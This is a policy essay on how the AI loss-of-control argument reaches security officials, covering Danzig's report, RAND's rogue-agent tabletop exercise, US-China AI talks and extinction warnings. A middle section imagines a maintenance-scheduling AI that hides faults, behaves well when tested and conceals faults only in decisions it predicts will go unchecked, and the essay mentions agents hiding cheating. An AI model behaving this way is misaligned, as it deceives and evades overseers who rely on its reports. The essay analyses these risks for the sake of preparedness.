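In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (May 2018), Danzig accepted that the American military has strong reasons to want better technology than its rivals, but denied that superiority would make the country secure. New military technologies are complex and opaque, and they interact with one another. Experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and computer networks led him to expect accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", meaning behavior that arises when systems interact in ways nobody planned.

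He argued that superior weapons may deter an enemy from attacking but can't deter an accident. Rivals also copy new technology quickly and will probably spend less on making it safe. Pursuing superiority would therefore increase the danger, and the American security establishment "will lose control of what it creates".

Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with him, gives examples from his work and other sources. The Castle Bravo nuclear test at Bikini Atoll was bigger than its designers had estimated and exposed more than 600 people to fallout. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile system misidentified a British jet as hostile, its operators didn't override it in time, and the missile killed both crewmen. The Army then ordered Patriot batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order and turned automatic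 mode back on, and a US Navy pilot died.

Danzig cited 1914 as an example of a system that escaped the control of people who only partly understood it, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did a year later. The Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia without involving France, and his generals told him that the mobilization plans were too interwoven to change. An enemy could also sabotage a machine-learning system by feeding it bad data, much as people taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist abuse.

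Danzig had little faith in the usual safeguard of having a person approve each decision. Commanders now learn most of what they know about a battle from computers, so they can't check the computers independently. In a scenario published by Breaking Defense, an AI system blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the American power grid. A person still decides whether to retaliate, but any retaliation would target the wrong country.

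He wanted the military to move some of its planning effort from enemy attacks to accidents, to design systems that fail safely and recover quickly, and to agree on accident reporting and contingency plans with its opponents. He also reproduced a checklist that Jason Matheny used at IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency. Program managers can answer its questions without having an opinion about superintelligence. The questions include how long a major rival would need to turn a new technology into a weapon, and whether the United States would regret developing it if somebody stole it.

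Although Danzig wrote about accidents, he kept much of the loss-of-control argument. In his version, the danger doesn't depend on an enemy, and planning shouldn't wait for proof, since he thought nobody could reliably estimate the risk. He also thought that once the military depended on a technology, regaining control would be extremely costly, perhaps impossible. He mostly left out machines with purposes of their own. Breaking Defense calls a military AI that turns hostile "just one extreme case" and reports that he thought simple error far more likely.

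Open Philanthropy, which funds work on global catastrophic risks, paid for the report. It then recommended another $400,352 for Danzig to present the report's ideas to American officials and national security leaders abroad. At the launch, CNAS put him on a panel with James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and with officials from IARPA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

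Any effect on policy seems small. Eight years later, Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment. But researchers kept studying military accidents. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces several, including the Patriot deaths and the USS Vincennes's 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner, to flaws in how the military buys software. Contractors often write the software, and the people who will use it in combat have little say. This makes the accidents a procurement problem, and the Pentagon has many people who work on procurement.

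### RAND's emergency

Emergency planners routinely prepare for events without knowing when they will happen or what form they will take. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) applied methods from counterterrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning to AI, with loss of control as one of three scenarios. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) published a fuller version for RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*.

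Somani and colleagues found gaps in how governments and companies would detect an incident, escalate it and contain it. Detection depends mostly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, but a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Nobody has set a clear threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency. Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain a capable system, particularly if it gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommended that companies write escalation procedures and practice them regularly, and that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.

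RAND also simulated such an emergency in a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran it four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

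The first turn began after a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence agencies reported similar attacks around the world. The players had to advise the president on whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. They considered shutting down digital systems and taking military action against suspected states. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents were spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knew their motives.

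The players couldn't tell a rogue AI from a human attacker. The first briefing didn't contain the answer and the second gave it to them, so the exercise doesn't show how well real intelligence agencies would do. It did show that the response players wanted depended heavily on who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would head off Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly request while mobilizing against China.

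These players couldn't choose their main response until they knew who had attacked. This is a problem for the emergency version, which is attractive partly because it seems to make the cause matter less, just as firefighters can put out a fire before they know who lit it. The players did identify some steps that made sense in every case, such as strengthening critical infrastructure defenses, isolating possibly compromised data centers, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and drones.

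RAND drew up a list of what the government would need before such a crisis:

- people who can quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI system and trace an attack to its source, probably with help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts
- backups for critical infrastructure, and communications that an intruder hasn't compromised
- a detailed plan for finding and shutting down infected systems, including robots that foreign companies made

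The players doubted that the government could carry out a targeted shutdown today, and they weren't sure what to unplug first. They discussed counterattacks ranging from cutting off one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

RAND's players also wanted an analysis of the rogue agents' psychology, to work out what the agents wanted and how to communicate with them. Danzig had largely left out the machine's purposes, but the players asked about intent as soon as they faced an AI attacker, as they would have with any enemy. Presenting loss of control as an emergency can therefore lead officials back to the strangest part of the original argument, that an AI might have purposes of its own, at least while they are playing a game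 that takes this for granted.

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials played in the fourth session, which had no analysts, while the third session had one official among 12 players. RAND pooled the notes from all four sessions, so outsiders can't check whether the officials reacted differently from the analysts. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar, later sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each had 15 to 20 senior officials, which in total is about three times as many as in the American exercise.

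The Chinese government also treats AI security incidents as emergencies, classifying them alongside natural and national disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

### Decisions too fast for commanders

In the 2026 survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, practitioners ranked their concerns about military AI. Their top concern was that AI would speed up operations beyond what commanders can control, followed by fully autonomous lethal weapons and then the erosion of American superiority by adversaries' AI. Technical failures that start an unintended escalation ranked lower, which suggests that the loss-of-control argument appeals to this audience more when framed as a problem of command than as an accident. No respondent put "no concerns" in their top three.

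These respondents also wanted speed. When asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent chose speed of response, more than chose any other answer. A commander who fears losing control of fast decisions may still ask for faster AI because the enemy will have it too.

Some fast decisions are already safe enough to leave to machines. In *National Security & Defense*, a talk in Washington, Kelly (2025) gave the example of missile interceptors, such as Israel's Iron Dome. People can't react quickly enough to stop an incoming missile, but the situation is well defined, so engineers can design for it. Judging whether a rival's troop movement is a bluff is a much less well-defined problem. Kelly, who works at the Institute for Security and Technology, feared that people would trust AI's analysis so much that they would lose the ability to reason for themselves. He called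 this passive loss of control, as distinct from active loss of control, in which a powerful model overcomes its safeguards.

The version of the argument about military command keeps the passive kind of loss of control, in which a general still signs the orders but has no time to do anything except agree. It does not assume that anything is wrong with the AI, because the general would not be in charge even if every recommendation were correct.

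### A system that hides its aims

Suppose an air base uses an AI system to schedule aircraft repairs. During training, the system learned that people keep using a scheduler whose readiness figures look good, so it hides faults that would lower those figures. It can tell when it is being tested and behaves well during tests.

If an AI system makes 500 decisions in one shift and conceals a fault in five of them, an officer who has time to check 100 at random has about a two in three chance of finding at least one of the five. If the system makes 5,000 decisions, still with five faults, and she still checks 100, her chance falls to about 10 percent. This command problem would be the same if the faults were honest mistakes. But if the system can predict which decisions she will check, it can conceal faults only in the others, and she will find none of them, however many decisions it makes.

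Danzig's version deals with the damage better than with the cause. After a crash, spare aircraft and independent maintenance records would help the base recover, whatever caused the fault. He also wanted outside teams to look for failures, and they might find this one. But ordinary safety testing is designed for machines that behave the same whether or not engineers are watching, and an AI system might behave differently during a test.

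The emergency version acknowledges the problem of deception but doesn't solve it. Somani and colleagues list deception among the warning signs that researchers have already seen in AI models, but their plans for escalation and containment begin when somebody notices something, and nobody at this air base has. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* puts evidence of strategic concealment at level four of five on its severity scale, one step below a fundamental failure of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) matches three classes of severity to particular scenarios so that officials can respond in proportion. Officials can use either scale only after somebody has noticed an incident.

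The command version covers this case worst. Slowing the system down would give the officer more time, but she would spend it reading what the system had selected. She needs a source of information that the system doesn't control, such as a mechanic who inspects the equipment in person.

Security agencies do have long experience with spies in their own ranks who pass every check while secretly working toward other ends. They limit what any one employee can see, split up sensitive jobs and inspect without notice. The same measures would help at the air base. The comparison with a spy would probably persuade a counterintelligence officer more easily than a talk about misaligned goals, although it invites the familiar reply that a machine has no loyalties to betray.

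### Preparation without prevention

An AI safety researcher could object that these versions persuade officials by leaving out the part that matters. An official who thinks of AI failures as accidents may fund better testing and backup generators, but neither would stop a system that behaves well only when it is being watched. The emergency version also shifts attention away from prevention. Smith and colleagues expected crises, more than policies made in advance, to drive the government's decisions on AGI. Yet many of their players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread as far as the scenario described. If the players were right, emergency planning is a poor substitute for prevention.

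One argument for the emergency-planning framing is that officials will at least act on it. In the 2026 survey, large majorities rated emergency preparedness as effective against catastrophic AI risks. CNAS (2025) named incident response as one of three capacities the federal government should build to manage AI risks. Working backups would limit the harm from a deceptive system as well as from a broken one. Preparing for emergencies can also lead officials to consider prevention. In two of RAND's sessions, players worked backward from the disaster and debated whether to require shutdown switches in networked products, which a government would have to do years before a crisis.

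There has been little preparation so far. Eight years after *Technology Roulette* came out, respondents to the 2026 survey complained that nobody had a framework for acting on a warning sign, and that summer OpenAI was slow to grasp what its own agents were doing. The translated arguments may still have helped, because officials who had never heard them might have done even less, but nobody has compared officials who heard them with those who didn't.

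The objection is right about concealment, but speakers can still cover concealment. After telling officers about the Patriot deaths, a speaker could describe the OpenAI agents that tried to hide their cheating.

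## Loss of control as a danger the United States and China share

The players in RAND's exercise wanted China's help as soon as they learned that rogue AI agents, not Chinese hackers, had attacked Los Angeles. Some former officials argue that the two governments should arrange that kind of help before anything happens. They say an AI system that nobody controls would threaten both countries, whichever one built it. Neither can keep itself safe alone, because precautions in one country can't stop a system from escaping in the other. Cooperating on this danger would serve each government's own interests without requiring a concession from either.

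Diplomats are familiar with the idea that rivals can cooperate against a shared danger, since they spend much of their time making arrangements with governments they distrust. The year after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications line. They still distrusted each other, but both wanted to avoid starting a war by mistake.

Even people who assume the worst about China's intentions can accept this argument, because it only requires them to believe that Xi Jinping doesn't want to lose power to a machine. The competition argument, by contrast, depends on a particular reading of those intentions.

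In a November 2026 speech in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks with China would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a syndicated news story, he also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. He didn't say that the shared risks included AI escaping control, so he may have accepted the argument for cooperating on shared risks without applying it to loss of control.

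### Six days in Shanghai and Beijing

Three Americans took the argument to China in April 2026. Steven Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology is a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff. Mark Beall, who had told Congress about the two races the year before, runs the AI Policy Network. Karson Elmgren studies China at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They went as private researchers, so the trip was track 2 dialogue (talks between unofficial experts) rather than track 1 (talks between governments).

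In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) described how they divided up the case. Beall drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained how companies might monitor systems too complex for people to supervise unaided, partly by using other AI systems. Kelly listed warning signs, using a format modeled on the methods of intelligence agencies. They spoke at forums at Fudan University in Shanghai and in Beijing, and met privately with researchers, officials and people from industry. They told the audiences at both forums that common cause on these risks "is not a concession".

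They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured talks, but they had gone hoping to find one, and their account doesn't name the Chinese participants or describe what any of them said about loss of control. The trip is better evidence about the American side, because two people with long security careers thought loss of control was the right argument to make in China about two weeks before a summit.

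They also saw signs that Washington was moving the same way. The Wall Street Journal had described a standing effort within the administration to monitor AI risks, from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse, and a bipartisan congressional group planned to visit the same two cities.

### What the presidents agreed

The two countries' leaders first reached an agreement on this subject in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Peru, affirmed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This narrow agreement concerned what governments choose to hand over to AI. A system that escapes its operators is a different problem, although people use the phrase "human control" for both.

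President Trump met Xi three times in 2026 before the end of November. After the May meeting in Beijing, the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue without giving a date. Washington had issued no matching statement when the Center for Strategic and International Studies reviewed the summit in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Trump's comments suggested that the two sides discussed little about AI beyond shared safety standards.

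Officials held the first session in September during a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent, who led for the United States, used the meetings before Xi's state visit to work on a channel for AI emergencies. The officials handling AI were therefore mostly from finance and trade. They already had a working relationship with their counterparts but presumably knew less than weapons or computer specialists about how an AI system might fail.

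The written result came at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) puts AI seventh, after drug enforcement and before two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. The two countries agreed to:

- set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November
- establish a communication channel for AI incidents

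The White House's wording is almost the same, except that it calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text says "AI" throughout. The two governments have agreed to discuss AI in general, and might never discuss machines far more intelligent than people, but someone who reads only the American version could easily conclude that they are already doing so.

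Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what the two sides would have to tell each other. Before the summit, the Americans had proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Under that standard, OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face through the channel, since the victim was another American company and the damage was limited. The channel could miss the early stages of a serious escape for the same reason.

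Hours before the White House published its text, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. They wanted the two governments to make a habit of talking before a crisis. China's record gives them a good reason, because a line of communication is no use if one side won't answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defense chiefs.

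Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview he said more narrowly that nobody should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Both statements appear in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version would let an AI system act alone in operations that a government considers minor. A general who signs an AI system's recommendations without time to read them would probably satisfy either version.

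Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI goes beyond nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is one official's description. Neither side has explained how it will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### What Beijing means by control

Xi sounds more worried about AI than Trump does. During the September visit, Xi said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a syndicated news report.

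Chinese officials can mean several things by control, however. For years, "secure and controllable" in Chinese technology policy meant equipment that didn't leave the country dependent on foreign suppliers. The Communist Party also wants to control what chatbots tell people. If a popular Chinese chatbot began giving frank answers about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, officials in Beijing might well call that a loss of control, though officials in Washington wouldn't.

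Some official Chinese texts describe the danger that AI safety researchers have in mind. In a September 2024 safety framework, a national standards committee raised the possibility that AI might one day gather resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in November 2026. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

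The party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own members, so the essay is better evidence of that thinking than a speech written for foreigners, though it doesn't commit any ministry to act. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters after the September summit that the two presidents had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue, and he spoke of preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). That account contains nothing about systems that escape control.

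Experts in a long-running unofficial, or track 2, dialogue on AI and national security between the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing also found no agreed meaning for "loss of control". Definitions written in English differ too, so translation isn't the only problem. Two governments that exchange alerts need to agree on a definition first, or each will wonder why the other reported one event but not another.

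Some Americans suspect that Beijing talks about shared danger to get Washington to relax its controls on advanced chips. The suspicion has some basis. At the first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions. Wang said in September 2026 that the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other", and chip controls are the clearest example of such guarding.

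But China hasn't behaved as though access to chips were a condition for talks. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that chip controls didn't come up in May. By then, according to CSIS, the Commerce Department had reportedly licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to some Chinese companies, but reportedly none had shipped because Beijing was restricting purchases. Bessent still saw few orders in November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its rules again, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, but the meeting went ahead. Beijing may be holding out for better chips than the H200, which is Nvidia's second tier, but it has kept talking without them.

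Influence over international rules may matter to Beijing as much as chips do. In 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organization and offered Shanghai as its home, and *Qiushi* published its warning in an essay about global governance. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Officials who agree with him could accept everything *Qiushi* says about the danger and still reject the institution Beijing wants to build in response.

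### How much of the danger is shared

The claim that an escaped AI system threatens both countries is most convincing for hypothetical disasters. If AI systems took over factories worldwide, as in RAND's exercise, no government would be safe. But the victims that companies described in the summer 2026 cases were mostly firms and other organizations with no obvious connection to China, so a Chinese official could reasonably see those cases as American failures. Beijing might also think that its tight control of the internet would leave it better protected than its rivals, which would make the danger seem less equal.

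A serious accident can persuade rival governments to cooperate, as Chernobyl did. After the Soviet reactor exploded in April 1986, Moscow kept quiet for two days, until instruments at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. By September, governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to notify others of nuclear accidents that could cross their borders. Cold War rivals signed it because the fallout had reached other countries' farms, which made the shared danger hard to dispute. No AI accident has had this effect yet. Foreign governments might also have no way to discover an AI escape that nobody reported, since OpenAI's own staff overlooked their agents' behavior for weeks.

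The claim that neither country can prevent the danger alone is easier to defend, but it doesn't by itself lead to cooperation. Suppose that a country that rushes AI development has a 10 percent chance of a disastrous loss of control, that a careful country has a 2 percent chance, and that a disaster in either country would ruin both.

| | China hurries | China takes care |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States hurries** | 19 percent | 12 percent |
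| **The United States takes care** | 12 percent | 4 percent |

The United States would reduce the risk from 19 percent to about 12 percent by taking care alone, but it would need China to do the same to reach 4 percent. So far, this supports the argument that the two countries share the danger.

Haste has rewards too, however. Suppose each government thinks that gaining a lead, or avoiding falling behind, is worth accepting up to 10 extra points of risk. Taking care saves it only seven or eight points, whatever the other government does, so each one hurries. They end up at 19 percent and with no lead, since both hurried, although they would both prefer 4. A shared danger can make two governments want the same agreement without giving either a reason to keep it. (If officials came to believe that haste carried a 40 percent chance of disaster, taking care would save each of them far more than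 10 points, and they might slow down without any agreement.)

The argument is therefore right that some kinds of cooperation need no trust. A government that warns its rival about an escaped system, or shares a method for shutting down infected data centers, protects itself whatever the rival's motives are. But a government that slows AI development alone gives up its chance of a lead, so it would want to see inside the other side's data centers before agreeing to slow down. Both governments have so far limited themselves to cooperation that needs no trust.

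### Delay, espionage and promises

Skeptics worry that Beijing will use talks to gain time. American officials have sometimes held back for the sake of diplomacy. CSIS reports that in December 2025 the administration paused plans to punish China for Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data, because some officials feared that sanctions would damage a trade deal. Since the AI dialogue began inside the trade negotiations, officials could face the same pressure to hold back on AI.

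They don't seem to have done so yet. The new chip rules came days before a summit, and a government eager to please would have waited. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and the published September agreement doesn't require any company to slow down. The delay objection is a good reason to be careful about a future deal on the pace of development, but it is a weak argument against a communication channel.

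Espionage is harder to answer. In his November speech Bessent expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release. A detailed account of how a company tests its model for dangerous abilities could also tell a spy what the model can do and which safeguards are weakest. China-linked hackers have placed themselves inside American power, water and communications networks, and three leading American developers have reported attempts to copy their models' abilities. (Trump didn't help the case for suspicion. Asked whether he had raised cyberattacks with Xi in May, he said "what they do, we do too".)

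Officials could limit this risk by choosing what to share. To warn another government that an AI system is spreading through networks, they would have to describe how it behaves and how to recognize it, but not hand over the model. AI companies already publish a good deal of their research on monitoring and on models that deceive their testers, so an American official would give away very little by explaining it to Beijing. The difficult requests will be about unpublished tests of the newest systems, and Bessent hasn't said what he would refuse to share.

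Some promises also can't be checked. No inspector could tell whether a Chinese officer decided to launch a missile or just approved a computer's proposal, and the Chinese would have the same trouble checking the Americans. Defenders of the agreement can reply that each government has its own reasons to keep such a promise, because no leader wants a machine to start a war without permission. This is probably true of nuclear launch, although a promise that both governments would keep anyway is safe to make mainly because it changes so little. The defenders' argument is less certain in a fast naval battle, where the side that waits for a human might lose ships.

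### Misuse has moved further than loss of control

The governments have been discussing three dangers at once, and their progress on each differs.

| Danger | Furthest official step | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI making military decisions | Both presidents endorsed human control of nuclear use in 2024, and Bessent says they extended it to major operations in 2026 | A meaning for "major" and any way to check |
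| People misusing AI | Wang Yi says the presidents agreed to prevent it jointly | Which people, and what each side would do |
| AI escaping control | An incident channel that might cover it | A definition of an incident |

The September texts don't mention loss of control. Both governments came closer to doing so in 2023, when they and more than two dozen others endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control". The two governments' own talks haven't yet gone that far. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, however, went to China for unofficial talks specifically about systems that people can't correct.

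Misuse is probably easier for officials to discuss because they can blame somebody else. Two governments can agree that terrorists shouldn't have help with pathogens without either admitting a failure of its own. But an official who reports a loss of control has to tell a rival government that a company in the official's own country, or perhaps its military, made a system it couldn't stop.

A joint effort against misuse only works while the wrongdoer is a third party. At Geneva in 2024 the Americans complained about China's own misuse of AI. In his interview after Shenzhen, Bessent warned about "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and called the American companies' lead the best defense against them. This gives Chinese officials reason to wonder whether a joint effort is partly aimed at Beijing. Loss of control is the easier subject in that one respect, because neither government is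 the enemy.

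## Extinction warnings and the reputation of those who give them

Diplomats can plan for an escaped AI system without discussing human extinction, and some people who brief officials on AI would never raise the subject. They believe that a speaker who says "extinction" loses the official's trust and also reduces the official's trust in colleagues who never used the word.

### What the warnings predict

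Extinction means that everybody dies. A pandemic that killed seven billion people would be the worst catastrophe in history, but it would not be extinction, because more than a billion people would survive. Loss of control means that people are no longer in charge, which could be permanent without killing anyone. Extinction could also happen while people still controlled the AI. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) sorts doomsday scenarios into those where a self-improving AI takes over and those where a rogue state or criminals use AI, for example to spread a disease.

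The warnings of September 2026 mixed these predictions together. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic after about four months, wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. The post passed 150 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with him. Others also gave warnings, including Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the government's AI testing center, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

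| Who | What might happen | By when | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | The end of the decade | The people building AI believe it "could" happen |
| Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | More than 10 percent |
| Christiano | Irreversible loss of control, in which most people could die | The very near term | A "meaningful" risk |
| Amodei | A swarm of AI agents takes over the internet | Six months to a year | Possible, unless companies spend more time on safeguards |
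| Median practitioner in the 2026 survey | AI operates outside human control | Within ten years | 33 percent |

Only Coxon and Hubinger were talking about extinction. Christiano predicted something slightly different, but The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* counts him among the supporters of Coxon's warning. The numbers are also easy to confuse. A week earlier, the headline *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) referred to officials' estimates of the chance of losing control. A reader who then saw Hubinger's 10 percent might conclude that the officials agreed with him, but most of them put the chance of extinction over fifty years below 1 percent.

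### Two claims about credibility

The reputational worry combines two claims. The first is that an official who hears a speaker warn of extinction will trust that speaker less, including on other subjects. The second is that the distrust will spread to the speaker's colleagues and to other arguments, such as the one about biological weapons. The first claim could be true and the second false, because an official could dismiss one researcher as excitable and still read a coworker's paper on pathogens.

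There is good reason to expect that people who warn of extinction will lose credibility, even if their estimates are right. Suppose Hubinger is right that the chance is 10 percent. There is then a 90 percent chance that everyone is alive at the end of the decade, and officials would remember him as the man who said AI would kill them, which he never said. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to give him credit, as people do for a forecaster when a predicted hurricane arrives.

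*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) has the most direct testimony, from an anonymous senior Democrat on a House committee. The lawmaker thought Coxon was wrong, and said that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. But the same lawmaker supported creating a select committee on AI, partly because it would save staff from learning the subject. So the warning could damage the speaker's credibility with this lawmaker without losing the lawmaker's support for the cause.

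Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the best-known rejection two days after Coxon's post. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) quotes him telling a defense conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". He grouped the destruction of humanity with 40 percent unemployment and fear of data centers, and called Coxon's post "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". This gives the spreading claim some support, because he dismissed a forecast about jobs along with the one about extinction.

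Michael's remarks are weaker evidence that Coxon damaged anyone's standing, because Anthropic already had little credibility with him. He had helped lead the Pentagon's negotiations with the company, which broke down earlier in the year, and by the time he spoke the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from it. He is also in charge of getting the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

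Official documents rarely mention extinction. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, found three passages about AI's dangers in the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment. One of them called it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines", but none mentioned extinction or superintelligence. He also cites a RAND assessment of global catastrophic risks for the Department of Homeland Security, which described AI as adding "entropy and chaos" to existing problems and said that this didn't require superintelligence. An agency might omit extinction because its analysts don't believe in it, because they have no evidence to assess, or because the White House wouldn't like it. Whatever the reason, anyone who mentions extinction to an intelligence officer is using a word that the officer's own institution avoids.

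### Washington in 2023 and 2024

The idea that extinction warnings damage the reputation of everyone associated with them comes largely from press coverage early in the debate. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a Politico article from December 2023, described effective altruists arriving in Washington with "a fervor more akin to religious converts than policy professionals". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members saw AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy, was paying for staff in congressional offices and research at think tanks. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called the movement a "cult".

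According to the article, Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of complex systems at Delft University of Technology, no longer wanted to call his work "AI safety" because "it's a tainted word now". This is the clearest case of the reputational damage affecting someone who hadn't given the warning, but Dobbe is a Dutch academic and was explaining his own choice of label, not describing a snub from an official.

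In March 2024 the State Department received similar treatment for a report it had commissioned from Gladstone AI. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* criticized the report for comparing AI with nuclear weapons and proposing possible jail time for unauthorized AI development. Much of the article, however, was about personal and institutional ties. It connected one of the report's authors to LessWrong and to Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, brought in RAND because of its funding and its chief executive, and mentioned a reported staff revolt at a federal standards agency over the planned hiring of Christiano, who had put the odds of disaster at about 50 percent.

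The stigma certainly spread in the press, where the Daily Beast treated a think tank, a consultancy and a job candidate as one group. It is much harder to find a defense or intelligence official who did the same. The Daily Beast article quotes none, and most of the critics in Politico's account were academics, biosecurity researchers and members of Congress worried about racial bias. Christiano still got the job, and RAND continued to advise the government, including the Department of Homeland Security.

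### Alarm in the Senate and veterans who signed

Coxon's warning also won support in Congress. Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously", according to Tuoi Tre News' *More US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who usually opposes heavy regulation, called the risk "scary as hell". Dozens of members of Congress demanded action. Senior people in the field also backed the warning. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected AI researchers, told the BBC that a 10 percent risk of extinction was a not unreasonable estimate.

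Solender reported, however, that Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the matter as pressing, and the House had four working days left before the November elections. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. All these people are politicians, who hear from frightened voters, unlike colonels or intelligence analysts.

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025, was a better test of the profession itself. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signers Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the National Security Council. Fortune (2025) also reported Mullen's signature at the time. Mark Beall, who had told Congress in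 June 2025 about a race toward superintelligence, signed too.

The statement, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, doesn't contain the word "extinction", though the institute's announcement lists it as a possibility. Wolfsthal's published comment was about technology escaping human control. Only Beall's referred to extinction directly, and he was citing other people's warnings. He wrote that when researchers give such warnings and technology executives build themselves bunkers, "prudence demands we listen". The veterans' signatures are therefore good evidence that a drastic request doesn't put off everyone with a security career, but weaker evidence of how such people react to the word "extinction". Most had also left government, so they had less to lose than a serving officer.

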